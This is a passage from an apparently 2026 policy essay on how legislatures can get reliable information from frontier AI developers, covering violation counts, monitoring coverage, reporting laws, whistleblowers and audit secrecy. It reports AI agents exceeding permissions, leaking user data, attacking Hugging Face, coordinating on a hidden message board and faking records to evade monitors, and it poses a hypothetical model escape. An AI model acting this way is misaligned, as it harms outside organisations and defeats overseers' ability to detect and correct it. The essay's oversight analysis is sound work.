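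Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much of this access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make and how far into the target model it could read. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, so a probe with more access could read more of the layers between the question and the answer.

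The probes had three tasks:

- Estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models. More queries and larger probes helped more than access to the internals.
- Detecting whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's response to a different input, using 1,500 small models. Access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most.
- Detecting lies by four large language models. Seeing one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. When the lies were of a kind the probe hadn't met in training, further access didn't always help, but a larger probe did.

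A developer that won't reveal a model's internals can sometimes compensate by allowing the auditor more queries and computing power. That trade looks bad if the auditor suspects the company of faking the answers. It would be unwise to rely on the exact results, because the first two experiments used tiny artificial models and the researchers trained their probes on cases where they already knew the truth. The researchers also didn't vary access to logs or documents, which matter more for most of the questions in the table.

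### How often did models exceed their limits?

Casar asked how often OpenAI's internal models had exceeded their permissions in the past year. If a developer answered only "12", a legislator couldn't tell whether the company had good control of its models or had barely looked for violations.

The number of incidents a company reports depends first on what it counts as one incident. On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, as Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. Mint described at least 53 incidents, each involving an image. If one agent had posted all the images at once, a company could reasonably call that one incident or 53. The attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem, since about 700 agents took part.

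"Authorised" is also ambiguous. OpenAI has said that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. An agent that visits a government website because nobody told it not to has arguably broken no rule. A strict count of broken rules would omit such cases and favour the companies with the fewest rules.

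How a developer classifies an incident can also affect whether a legislature learns of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later saw the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models resorted to strategies nobody intended in order to solve hard tasks. A legislature that asked about "misalignment incidents" in July might not have been told about the worst one.

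A workable definition would count every run in which a model did something its operators had forbidden, or would have blocked if they had foreseen it, whether or not it caused harm. A run is one agent working on one task. Exercises in which staff tell a model to misbehave would go in a separate column.

Now suppose the developer applies this definition. All the figures in the table are invented.

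| Invented figures for one year | Coding agents | Research and test agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Runs monitored | 8,100,000 (90%) | 200,000 (20%) | 8,300,000 (83%) |
| Confirmed violations | 162 | 100 | 262 |
| Violations per million monitored runs | 20 | 500 | 32 |
| Estimated violations in all runs | 180 | 500 | 680 |
| Estimate if monitoring catches 80% | 225 | 625 | 850 |

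The company's original answer of 12 might have been honest if it had counted only the cases in which a model got into someone else's computers. It has confirmed 262 cases under the broader definition.

The company monitored 83% of all runs but only a fifth of its research and test runs, where violations were 25 times as common as in other runs. Adjusting the total number of detected violations for 83% coverage gives an estimate of about 316. Adjusting each group separately gives 680, because most violations occurred in the research and test runs, which mostly went unmonitored. This is a realistic worry, since Metz and Stone reported that the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without automatic review of risky activity.

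The estimate of 680 assumes that unmonitored runs resemble monitored ones in the same group. Unmonitored runs might be worse if staff switch off monitoring for the most aggressive tests, or better if they skip it for trivial jobs. The company should say which of these is the case.

The total number of runs also matters for judging a trend. If confirmed violations doubled next year while the number of runs quadrupled, the company would be controlling its agents better, although outsiders would face twice as many violations. A company can also lower its count by monitoring fewer runs. If this company had monitored 10% of its research and test runs, it would have confirmed about 50 violations there instead of 100, and might have reported the lower count as an improvement.

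Finally, someone has to estimate how many violations the monitors missed. Reading a random sample of runs works badly for rare events. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged runs and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million, by a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence. That is 15 times the rate that the monitors detected among coding agents. A better method is to plant violations and count how many the monitors catch. If testers staged 200 and the monitors caught 160, the catch rate would be 80%, which would raise the estimate from 680 to 850. The true figure is probably higher still if real violations are harder to spot than staged ones, and they may be, because OpenAI's agents sometimes faked their records.

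OpenAI has published one partial count of this kind, for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months and found about 1,000 that triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests; the monitor also caught every case that employees had reported separately. That comparison is a fair start, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice, so it doesn't show whether the monitor catches subtler cases.

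In one request, a legislator could ask the company to report, for each type of internal use, the number of runs, the share monitored, the confirmed violations by severity, and the result of the latest test for missed cases. The company should date its answer and update it, since some violations will be discovered only after it has answered.

### Fifty petabytes of logs

A committee that obtained a developer's raw logs would probably still need summaries of them. OpenAI has had its own logs all along and is still searching them. Sada El-Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* reports OpenAI's estimate that one person reading without sleep would need about 66 million years to get through 50 petabytes of English text.

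The company is working through the records month by month. AI systems search for cases in which a model reached or changed a website, or handled passwords and other credentials. Human investigators then examine the evidence, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The investigators see only what the AI systems pass on, so the results depend heavily on how well those systems identify relevant cases.

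A log entry also needs interpretation, because it may show that an agent downloaded a file but not whether the agent had permission or whether the owner meant the file to be public. OpenAI often can't tell, and it sends a notice when it is unsure, so not all of the 100 or so organisations it had notified by 26 September had suffered a break-in. Checking also takes time. Sada El-Balad reports that after finding that agents had reached non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website, OpenAI reviewed the case for 48 hours before it told the state.

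People also don't always understand what they have seen. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert didn't know about the agents' message board, although an OpenAI team had seen it in May, according to OpenAI. A committee with a copy of the logs would have been in a much worse position than those leaders.

The figures from the September search are hard to compare because some count incidents and others count notifications to institutions. On the 17th, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new disclosure policy, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. On the 25th, it said it had alerted "dozens" of institutions, and more than 100 notices had been sent by the 26th. These figures don't show a surge in bad behaviour over those nine days, because the search was turning up events from months earlier.

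Before it asks for the data, a committee should find out what the filter looks for, how many planted cases it catches, which months the company has finished searching and which systems kept no logs. In September, outside researchers discovered that agents had been swapping information on a German programming wiki. A committee could ask OpenAI whether it had already found that activity and, if not, why its search had missed it.

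### Do legislators need the technical records?

To vote on laws, legislators need conclusions they can understand, such as "violations are rare in ordinary coding and common in testing". Most can't read an agent's logs and shouldn't try. Technical records also take up staff time and might leak. It would be reasonable for a developer, or preferably an independent expert, to analyze the records and send the legislature the result.

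This is right about who should do the reading, but an accurate conclusion can still leave the wrong impression. In an early account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as serious in its "review to date", and only "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. As far as anyone knows, the claim about severity is still true. But more than 100 organisations had received notices by late September, which a legislator who read that account would not have expected.

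Conclusions can also be wrong without the people who reached them knowing it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff traced the 27 June alert to the message board and decided that the test didn't need to stop. If Congress had asked that week, the company might truthfully have answered that it had investigated an alert and found no reason to halt the test. Only the record of what the staff saw and why they carried on would have given anyone grounds to disagree.

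A legislature therefore needs the conclusion, the figures behind it and a way for a competent person to check both. The check can be simple. In the invented example, an outside expert could pick 20 of the 262 confirmed violations at random and follow each one through the logs, from the first alert to the staff's decision. The expert has to choose the cases, because a company would naturally choose the ones it had handled well. The expert would learn fairly quickly whether the company describes its violations honestly, but would learn nothing about violations the monitors missed. To test for those, the expert would also need permission to plant violations and see whether the monitors catch them.

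## Which laws make developers report without being asked?

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report some information without being asked. New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. These laws create standing reporting duties, which require developers to publish or file specified information on a schedule or after a specified event.

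A standing duty to report has advantages over a letter from a member of Congress because the company can't legally ignore the duty, which also doesn't lapse when a Congress ends and applies whichever party chairs the committee. Representative Greg Casar could only ask OpenAI how often its models had exceeded their permissions, but a statute could require the company to report the figure every quarter.

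The drawback is that legislators have to decide in advance what they will want to know. So far they have mostly required developers to report to an agency, and they have set some of the reporting thresholds surprisingly high.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year, the company is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

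Every covered company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must send the office summaries of internal risk every three months, unless they specify another "reasonable" schedule.

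SB 53 requires no independent audit. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could comply by truthfully saying that it uses them very little. The fine of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended version copies much of SB 53, including both thresholds. Like SB 53, it requires no audit. But it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also tell a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services who owns them.

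Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its law, SB 315, shortly before two members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors of the later federal bill group SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as "closely related" frontier-safety statutes.

### What the European Commission can demand

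The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, wherever it trained them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must also publish a summary of their training data, but most of the technical documentation stays with the company until the Commission's AI Office asks for it. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines starting a year later.

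A voluntary code of practice fills in the deadlines. Signatories promise to file a first report within two days if a model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

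The Commission's power to follow up on what it receives matters more than the deadlines. It can demand documents and information, and fine a company that gives misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

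### The federal bills

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would put developers in three tiers.

Under this bill, any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to file transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Counting spending is sensible because a company with $60 million in revenue over three years and a $3 billion training budget would be too small for California's extra duties, but large under the bill.

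A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Large developers would file a disclosure statement every year and pay a fee. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The Under Secretary would publish a list of developers that had filed. Large developers could not legally train or operate a frontier model without a current statement.

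The bill would require two kinds of outside examination. In an annual compliance audit, an outside firm would check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether that framework was adequate. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and to report at least every six months. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which seems very hard to apply because nobody has a reliable way to estimate either one.

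This table compares the bill's July text with the laws in California, New York and the EU.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Not law; most duties a year after enactment |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties by revenue and spending |
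| Published | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Summary of training data | Framework, model reports and redacted audits |
| Filed | Incidents; summaries of internal risk | Incidents; ownership | Notification, incidents, and documents on demand | Incidents, summaries of internal risk, ownership and assessments |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
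| Independent audit | No | No | Outside evaluation under the code | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum fine for reporting failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation per day |

Because the bill's fines are daily, a developer that filed one incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million under the bill, compared with $1 million in California.

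The bill's prospects are uncertain. OpenAI endorsed its requirement for independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Trahan has been rewriting the bill, and by 1 December Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan published a summary on 19 November without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the summary, the new version would also leave stricter state laws in place. H.R. 9925 expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce a bill again.

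The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), another House bill, sets the same 15-day deadline for incident reports and would also let the government shut models down. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including one in internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

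Two bills from November would give the government information without relying on developers to decide that something had gone wrong. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

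The ROOT CAUSE Act would instead create a board in the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have no enforcement power. A board like this could have found out why OpenAI's staff let their tests continue in July, if it could compel the company to hand over its records.

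### What reaches the legislature

Under all of these laws, the agency receives much more information than the legislature does. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature an annual report on critical safety incidents, but only from 1 January 2027, so legislators are not entitled to any figures during the law's first year.

The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it gives a total of three incidents, legislators may not be able to tell whether three companies had one each or one company had all three. It doesn't have to cover the quarterly summaries of internal risk, and it can't include incidents that nobody reported.

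Aggregation works well for thousands of workplace accidents but badly for a handful of companies that may have few incidents. In a year with only one report, almost any useful description would identify the developer. The Legislature would do better to ask the office to use its power to share the underlying reports. It could request all of them each January, when the annual report arrives.

California's attorney general must also report every year, in anonymised form, on disclosures by employees. A rise in these disclosures without a rise in reported incidents would be a good reason for a hearing.

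New York's new office also has to issue annual reports. In the EU, the Commission must periodically tell the European Parliament how well the AI Act is working, with a full review due by August 2029. The Act does not entitle members of the Parliament to see the incident reports, and confidentiality rules bind the officials who hold them.

Congress would get a little more from the FRONTIER Act. From January 2028 it would receive an annual report on incidents, which would leave out much the same information as California's. It would also get a copy of every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power to issue them.

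The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The reports would cover how many verification organisations had licences, whether they could meet demand, and whether they were independent of the AI industry. The first would be due a year after enactment. Very large developers would not have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one, so the office would probably have no compulsory assessments to examine for its first report.

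The Under Secretary would keep individual incident reports and would have to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". A committee could still demand the reports, given how courts have treated confidentiality laws in disputes with Congress, but an official who wanted to stall would probably cite the need-to-know limit. Adding a sentence that says the two committees may see the reports would prevent that dispute.

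### Would a developer have to report an escape?

Suppose a developer covered by all of these laws is testing an unreleased model. The model gets out of its test environment and spends six hours on another company's servers, where it copies source code before staff shut it down. Nobody is hurt. Most people would call this a loss of control, and a legislature would want to hear about it.

California's SB 53 would not require a developer to report the copying of one company's code. Under the law, loss of control and theft of model weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means a single incident capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and copying one company's code falls far short of that.

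Now suppose that the model also faked its records to keep the developer's monitors from noticing. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but that exclusion would not apply here because the test had a different purpose. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception showed enough added risk. Its engineers might disagree about whether they had seen an alarming new ability or the kind of cheating on tests that is common among models.

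| Would the developer have to report? | Model escapes and copies code | It also fakes its records | It also causes an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Possibly, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
| New York | Probably not | Possibly, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |
| EU | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, if the Act covers the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably, within 72 hours | Probably, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |

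It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act requires a report in this case, for two reasons. The Act's duties apply to models on the market, so an unreleased model used only inside a company may not be covered. The Act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, and it's doubtful that copying code qualifies. The code of practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which a signatory might reasonably apply in this case.

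The FRONTIER Act does much better because its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a frontier model without requiring an injury. But the July text doesn't define the phrase. A developer could argue that it never lost control because its staff could switch the model off at any time and eventually did. The more natural reading is that a model has evaded control once it is operating somewhere its developer tried to keep it out of. Congress should write that reading into the Act, because the developer will be the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, probably within hours and with advice from its lawyers.

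SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Because there were no reports of injuries, the law would have required OpenAI to report to California only if the agents' deception met its test of materially increased risk. The deception might have met that test, since METR found faked command records in some transcripts, although it called the faking small in scale. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

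A shorter deadline might not have brought earlier news either. Counted from the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June and a 15-day one on 12 July, both before Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. But staff who saw no reason to stop the test would probably not have thought they had to report it to the government.

A legislature could reduce its dependence on such judgments by also requiring developers to file regular counts of all violations, including minor ones, along with the number of runs and the share monitored. Developers would still have to report serious cases within days. Anyone who knew how these systems behave would question a company that reported no violations for a year.

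The FRONTIER Act requires an incident report to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but wouldn't have to. A developer could satisfy the July text in three sentences. At a minimum, developers should report when staff first saw a sign of trouble, what they did next, and who outside the company was affected.

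### Employees as a check on filings

An agency that reads a developer's report usually can't see what the developer left out. If a quarterly summary covered risk from coding agents but omitted the research agents, which cause most of the problems, it would look complete to the Office of Emergency Services. An engineer who works on the research agents would notice the omission at once, and the law has to make it safe for that person to report it.

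SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

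Those protections don't cover contractors, or an ordinary programmer who happens to see an alarming log. They also don't list legislators among the people an employee may tell. California's general whistleblower law fills some of the gap. It protects any employee who gives information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, if the employee reasonably believes the information reveals a violation of the law. A committee that wants to hear from staff should therefore open a formal inquiry first. Even then, someone who described the escape above might not be protected, since the company may have broken no law by failing to report it.

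New York's legislature left special whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act, so the state's employees rely on its general labour law. The EU extended its whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees, to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much it can matter whom employees share information with. In autumn 2026 the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public facts don't settle who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that fear would make outside evaluations less informative whatever the reason for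 the firings. SB 53 doesn't name private evaluators as protected recipients, so an employee who wants its protection would be safer going to the attorney general.

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has no whistleblower protections. The June discussion draft it grew from, the Great American AI Act, included them, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. The bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, send the Under Secretary a confidential report about an incident, but nothing in it would stop an employer from firing an employee who did so. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the public. Insiders' reports seem to need mandatory review more than developers' reports do, because an insider's report may be the only evidence that a company's own filing is incomplete.

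Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security problems or violations to the government, including to members of Congress. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

A Utah bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia would have required developers to report incidents within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in that senate. He plans to reintroduce the proposal with protection for employees who disclose problems, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

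### How much of an audit should be public?

Until an audit law passes, developers and evaluators are negotiating the terms of outside evaluations themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

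The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. According to two anonymous people familiar with the talks, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by the 8th.

Both companies gave Reuters a milder account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies qualify the earlier account more than they deny it, because Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports gives it editorial control over the evaluators with the least power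 to object.

The companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but those secrets can include facts that evaluators need to judge the risk, as someone with experience of such disputes told Reuters. If an evaluator finds that a company doesn't monitor most of its research agents, the finding is sensitive because it concerns the company's defences, but it is also the main thing a legislator would want to know.

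Evaluators may also hold back even when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood Research said they feared deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this shaped how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Readers of a voluntary evaluation are therefore seeing, at least in part, what the evaluators thought the company could tolerate.

In November OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each on different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo for reasons including security and intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article based this point on Apollo's own announcement.

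The FRONTIER Act would weaken developers' bargaining position because they could no longer refuse an examination. A verification organisation would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the government's copy. The organisation would have to describe any limits on its access. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. Federal or state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they thought excessive, but Congress would have no such right. The developer would still choose and pay the organisation, so the organisation would face some pressure to please it.

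The rules for the annual compliance audit are weaker. The developer could make redactions to protect its trade secrets or "risk-prevention mechanisms", and the bill does not limit these redactions to what is reasonably necessary or provide a special procedure for challenging them. The bill is also unclear about which version the government receives. One clause gives the Under Secretary the redacted audit, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they redact. The Attorney General appears to get only the redacted version.

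The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" could protect passwords and detection methods, but I worry more that developers would use it to hide failures. If an audit found that monitoring covered only 20% of research runs, the developer could argue that publishing the figure would expose a gap in its defences, and under the July text that argument might well succeed. Congress could fix this by barring developers from redacting the auditor's conclusions, the period and systems covered, the limits on access, and the number and severity of failures. Developers could still hide which runs went unmonitored and how their monitors work.

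## How can a legislature keep secrets and understand what it is given?

A committee can protect a developer's most dangerous secrets by never taking copies of them, and it can understand the rest if it has people who know the subject. Congress has long experience handling secrets but is worse at understanding technology, partly because in 1995 it closed the office that explained technology to its members. A single committee that worked on AI for years would probably help with both problems, but the committee that filled this role for atomic energy ended up promoting the industry it oversaw.

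### What could leak

Model weights are the most dangerous material a committee could hold, and it would learn almost nothing from them. Nobody can usefully read them, and running the model takes expensive hardware. A thief with that hardware could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer could not recall the stolen copy. A committee that wants to know how a model behaves should have someone test it on the developer's own machines.

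Security details are a harder case because legislators need some of them. A committee can't judge how well a developer watches its agents without knowing which runs go unmonitored, but an attacker would want the same information. Publishing a description of the monitors might also help future models evade them, since models learn from public text. Much of this danger fades once the developer fixes the gap, so a committee could often publish a finding after a delay of some months.

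A leaked trade secret mostly hurts the developer. A rival could copy a training method, and a trade secret generally loses its legal protection once it becomes public. A developer cannot legally refuse a congressional subpoena on the ground of trade secrecy, so it has to rely on the committee to handle the material carefully.

Developers have some reason to be nervous about sharing secrets with a legislature. In 2024 the Library of Congress discovered that a foreign hacker had been reading emails between congressional offices and its staff, including researchers who advise members. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost an extract from a secret history of the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington, and nobody ever found it. Staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had written the history and sent him the extract to check. The committee had a good reason to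 consult an expert, but giving copies of a secret document to more people makes a loss more likely.

### Ways to protect the material

| Protection | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Passwords, personal data, working attack code | The company usually chooses what to black out |
| Closed session | Questions a witness can't safely answer in public | Outsiders can't check the answers |
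| Reading room | Logs and long internal documents | Searching and copying are difficult, and the host may watch |
| Cleared staff | Material the government has classified | The vetting tests trustworthiness, not knowledge of AI |
| Classified briefing | Foreign attempts to steal models | The agency chooses what to present, and members can't repeat it |
| Outside examiner | Weights, source code, live systems | The committee has to trust the examiner |

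Senate committees can close a meeting to protect some kinds of trade secret. The House rule on closed meetings lists national security, sensitive law enforcement information and breaches of a law or House rule, but doesn't mention trade secrets. House rules also give every member a general right of access to committee records, with a few exceptions, so a developer that hands a file to one House committee should assume that members outside the committee may ask to read it.

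Classification does only a limited amount to protect developers' information, because the government can generally classify only information that it produces, owns or controls. A developer's own test results don't become classified just because they are alarming, though an intelligence agency's report that a foreign government had tried to steal them probably would be.

Separating secret from public material can also exclude the best-informed people from an interview. In late November 2026, House Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from the interviews of Jensen Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer. According to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), a Republican spokesperson said the two remaining committees would handle unclassified matters and the Intelligence Committee would hold a separate classified session. Its chair, Rick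 Crawford, said classified material might otherwise come up in the interviews. Democrats said he hadn't formally requested the classified session. Several said their party had no part in the decision, according to Solender and Curi's *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (2026).

Crawford's worry was legitimate, because a question can reveal what the questioner knows. But Hendrix and Jackson record that Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how the chips had reached China. The committee, which was best placed to challenge Huang, was absent from the interview in which he said he had only "seen reports" of smuggling.

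Reading rooms seem the best compromise for logs, but a committee should control the room. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners, its staff read about six million pages at a CIA facility in Virginia, on computers the agency supplied. In 2010 the CIA removed roughly 900 documents it had already given them. The agency's inspector general later found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the network. An AI developer that hosts a reading room could also remove files or gain access to the staff's work. The committee should bring its own computers for notes and, on the first day, get a dated list of every file.

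An outside examiner can test the model weights and live systems that the committee shouldn't access itself. The examiner would report what happened, how many cases the tests covered and what the developer put off limits, but the committee would never receive the raw material. This works well only if the committee, not the developer, chooses the examiner and writes the questions.

### When a member discloses a secret

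A company that gives a secret to Congress can do very little if a member reveals it in the course of legislative work. The Speech or Debate Clause provides that members may not "be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either house, so neither a prosecutor nor the company can take the member to court over the disclosure.

*Gravel v. United States* (1972) shows how far the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress who disclose secrets. On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, where he read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and put all 47 volumes into the public record. He also arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print them. A grand jury then summoned Leonard Rodberg, an aide whom Gravel had hired on the day of the meeting.

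The Supreme Court held that the Clause protected Gravel's conduct at the meeting, and that it protected an aide's acts if they would have been legislative acts had the senator done them himself. But the Court refused, by five votes to four, to extend the protection to the deal with Beacon Press, because private publication was "in no way essential to the deliberations of the Senate". Prosecutors could also ask Rodberg where the documents came from, as long as the questions didn't touch legislative acts.

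Suppose a senator learns in confidence how a developer's monitors work. If she reads the description aloud at a hearing, the Speech or Debate Clause prevents the company from suing her, even if a rival or an attacker then uses the information. If she posts the same document on a personal website or gives it to a publisher, the Clause probably won't protect her, though the company would still have to show that she broke a law. An employee who leaked the document to her would get no protection from the Clause in either case.

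The remaining remedy is punishment by the chamber itself, which can censure a member by majority vote, expel one by a two-thirds vote, or take away a committee seat. Chambers rarely punish their own members severely, so developers have a fair argument for keeping model weights and live passwords out of Congress altogether.

Members can also be too careful about disclosing secrets. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false, but he didn't say so, and the public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leak. The Speech or Debate Clause would have protected Wyden in court if he had contradicted the director, but under Senate rules, members can be expelled for disclosing confidential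 business.

A member who learned in a closed session that a developer's public safety claims were false would be in the same position. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release a secret, after which the president has five days to object and the full Senate can settle the dispute. A committee on AI could adapt this procedure by giving the company a few days to object and then deciding for itself whether to release the information.

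### Who can explain the evidence?

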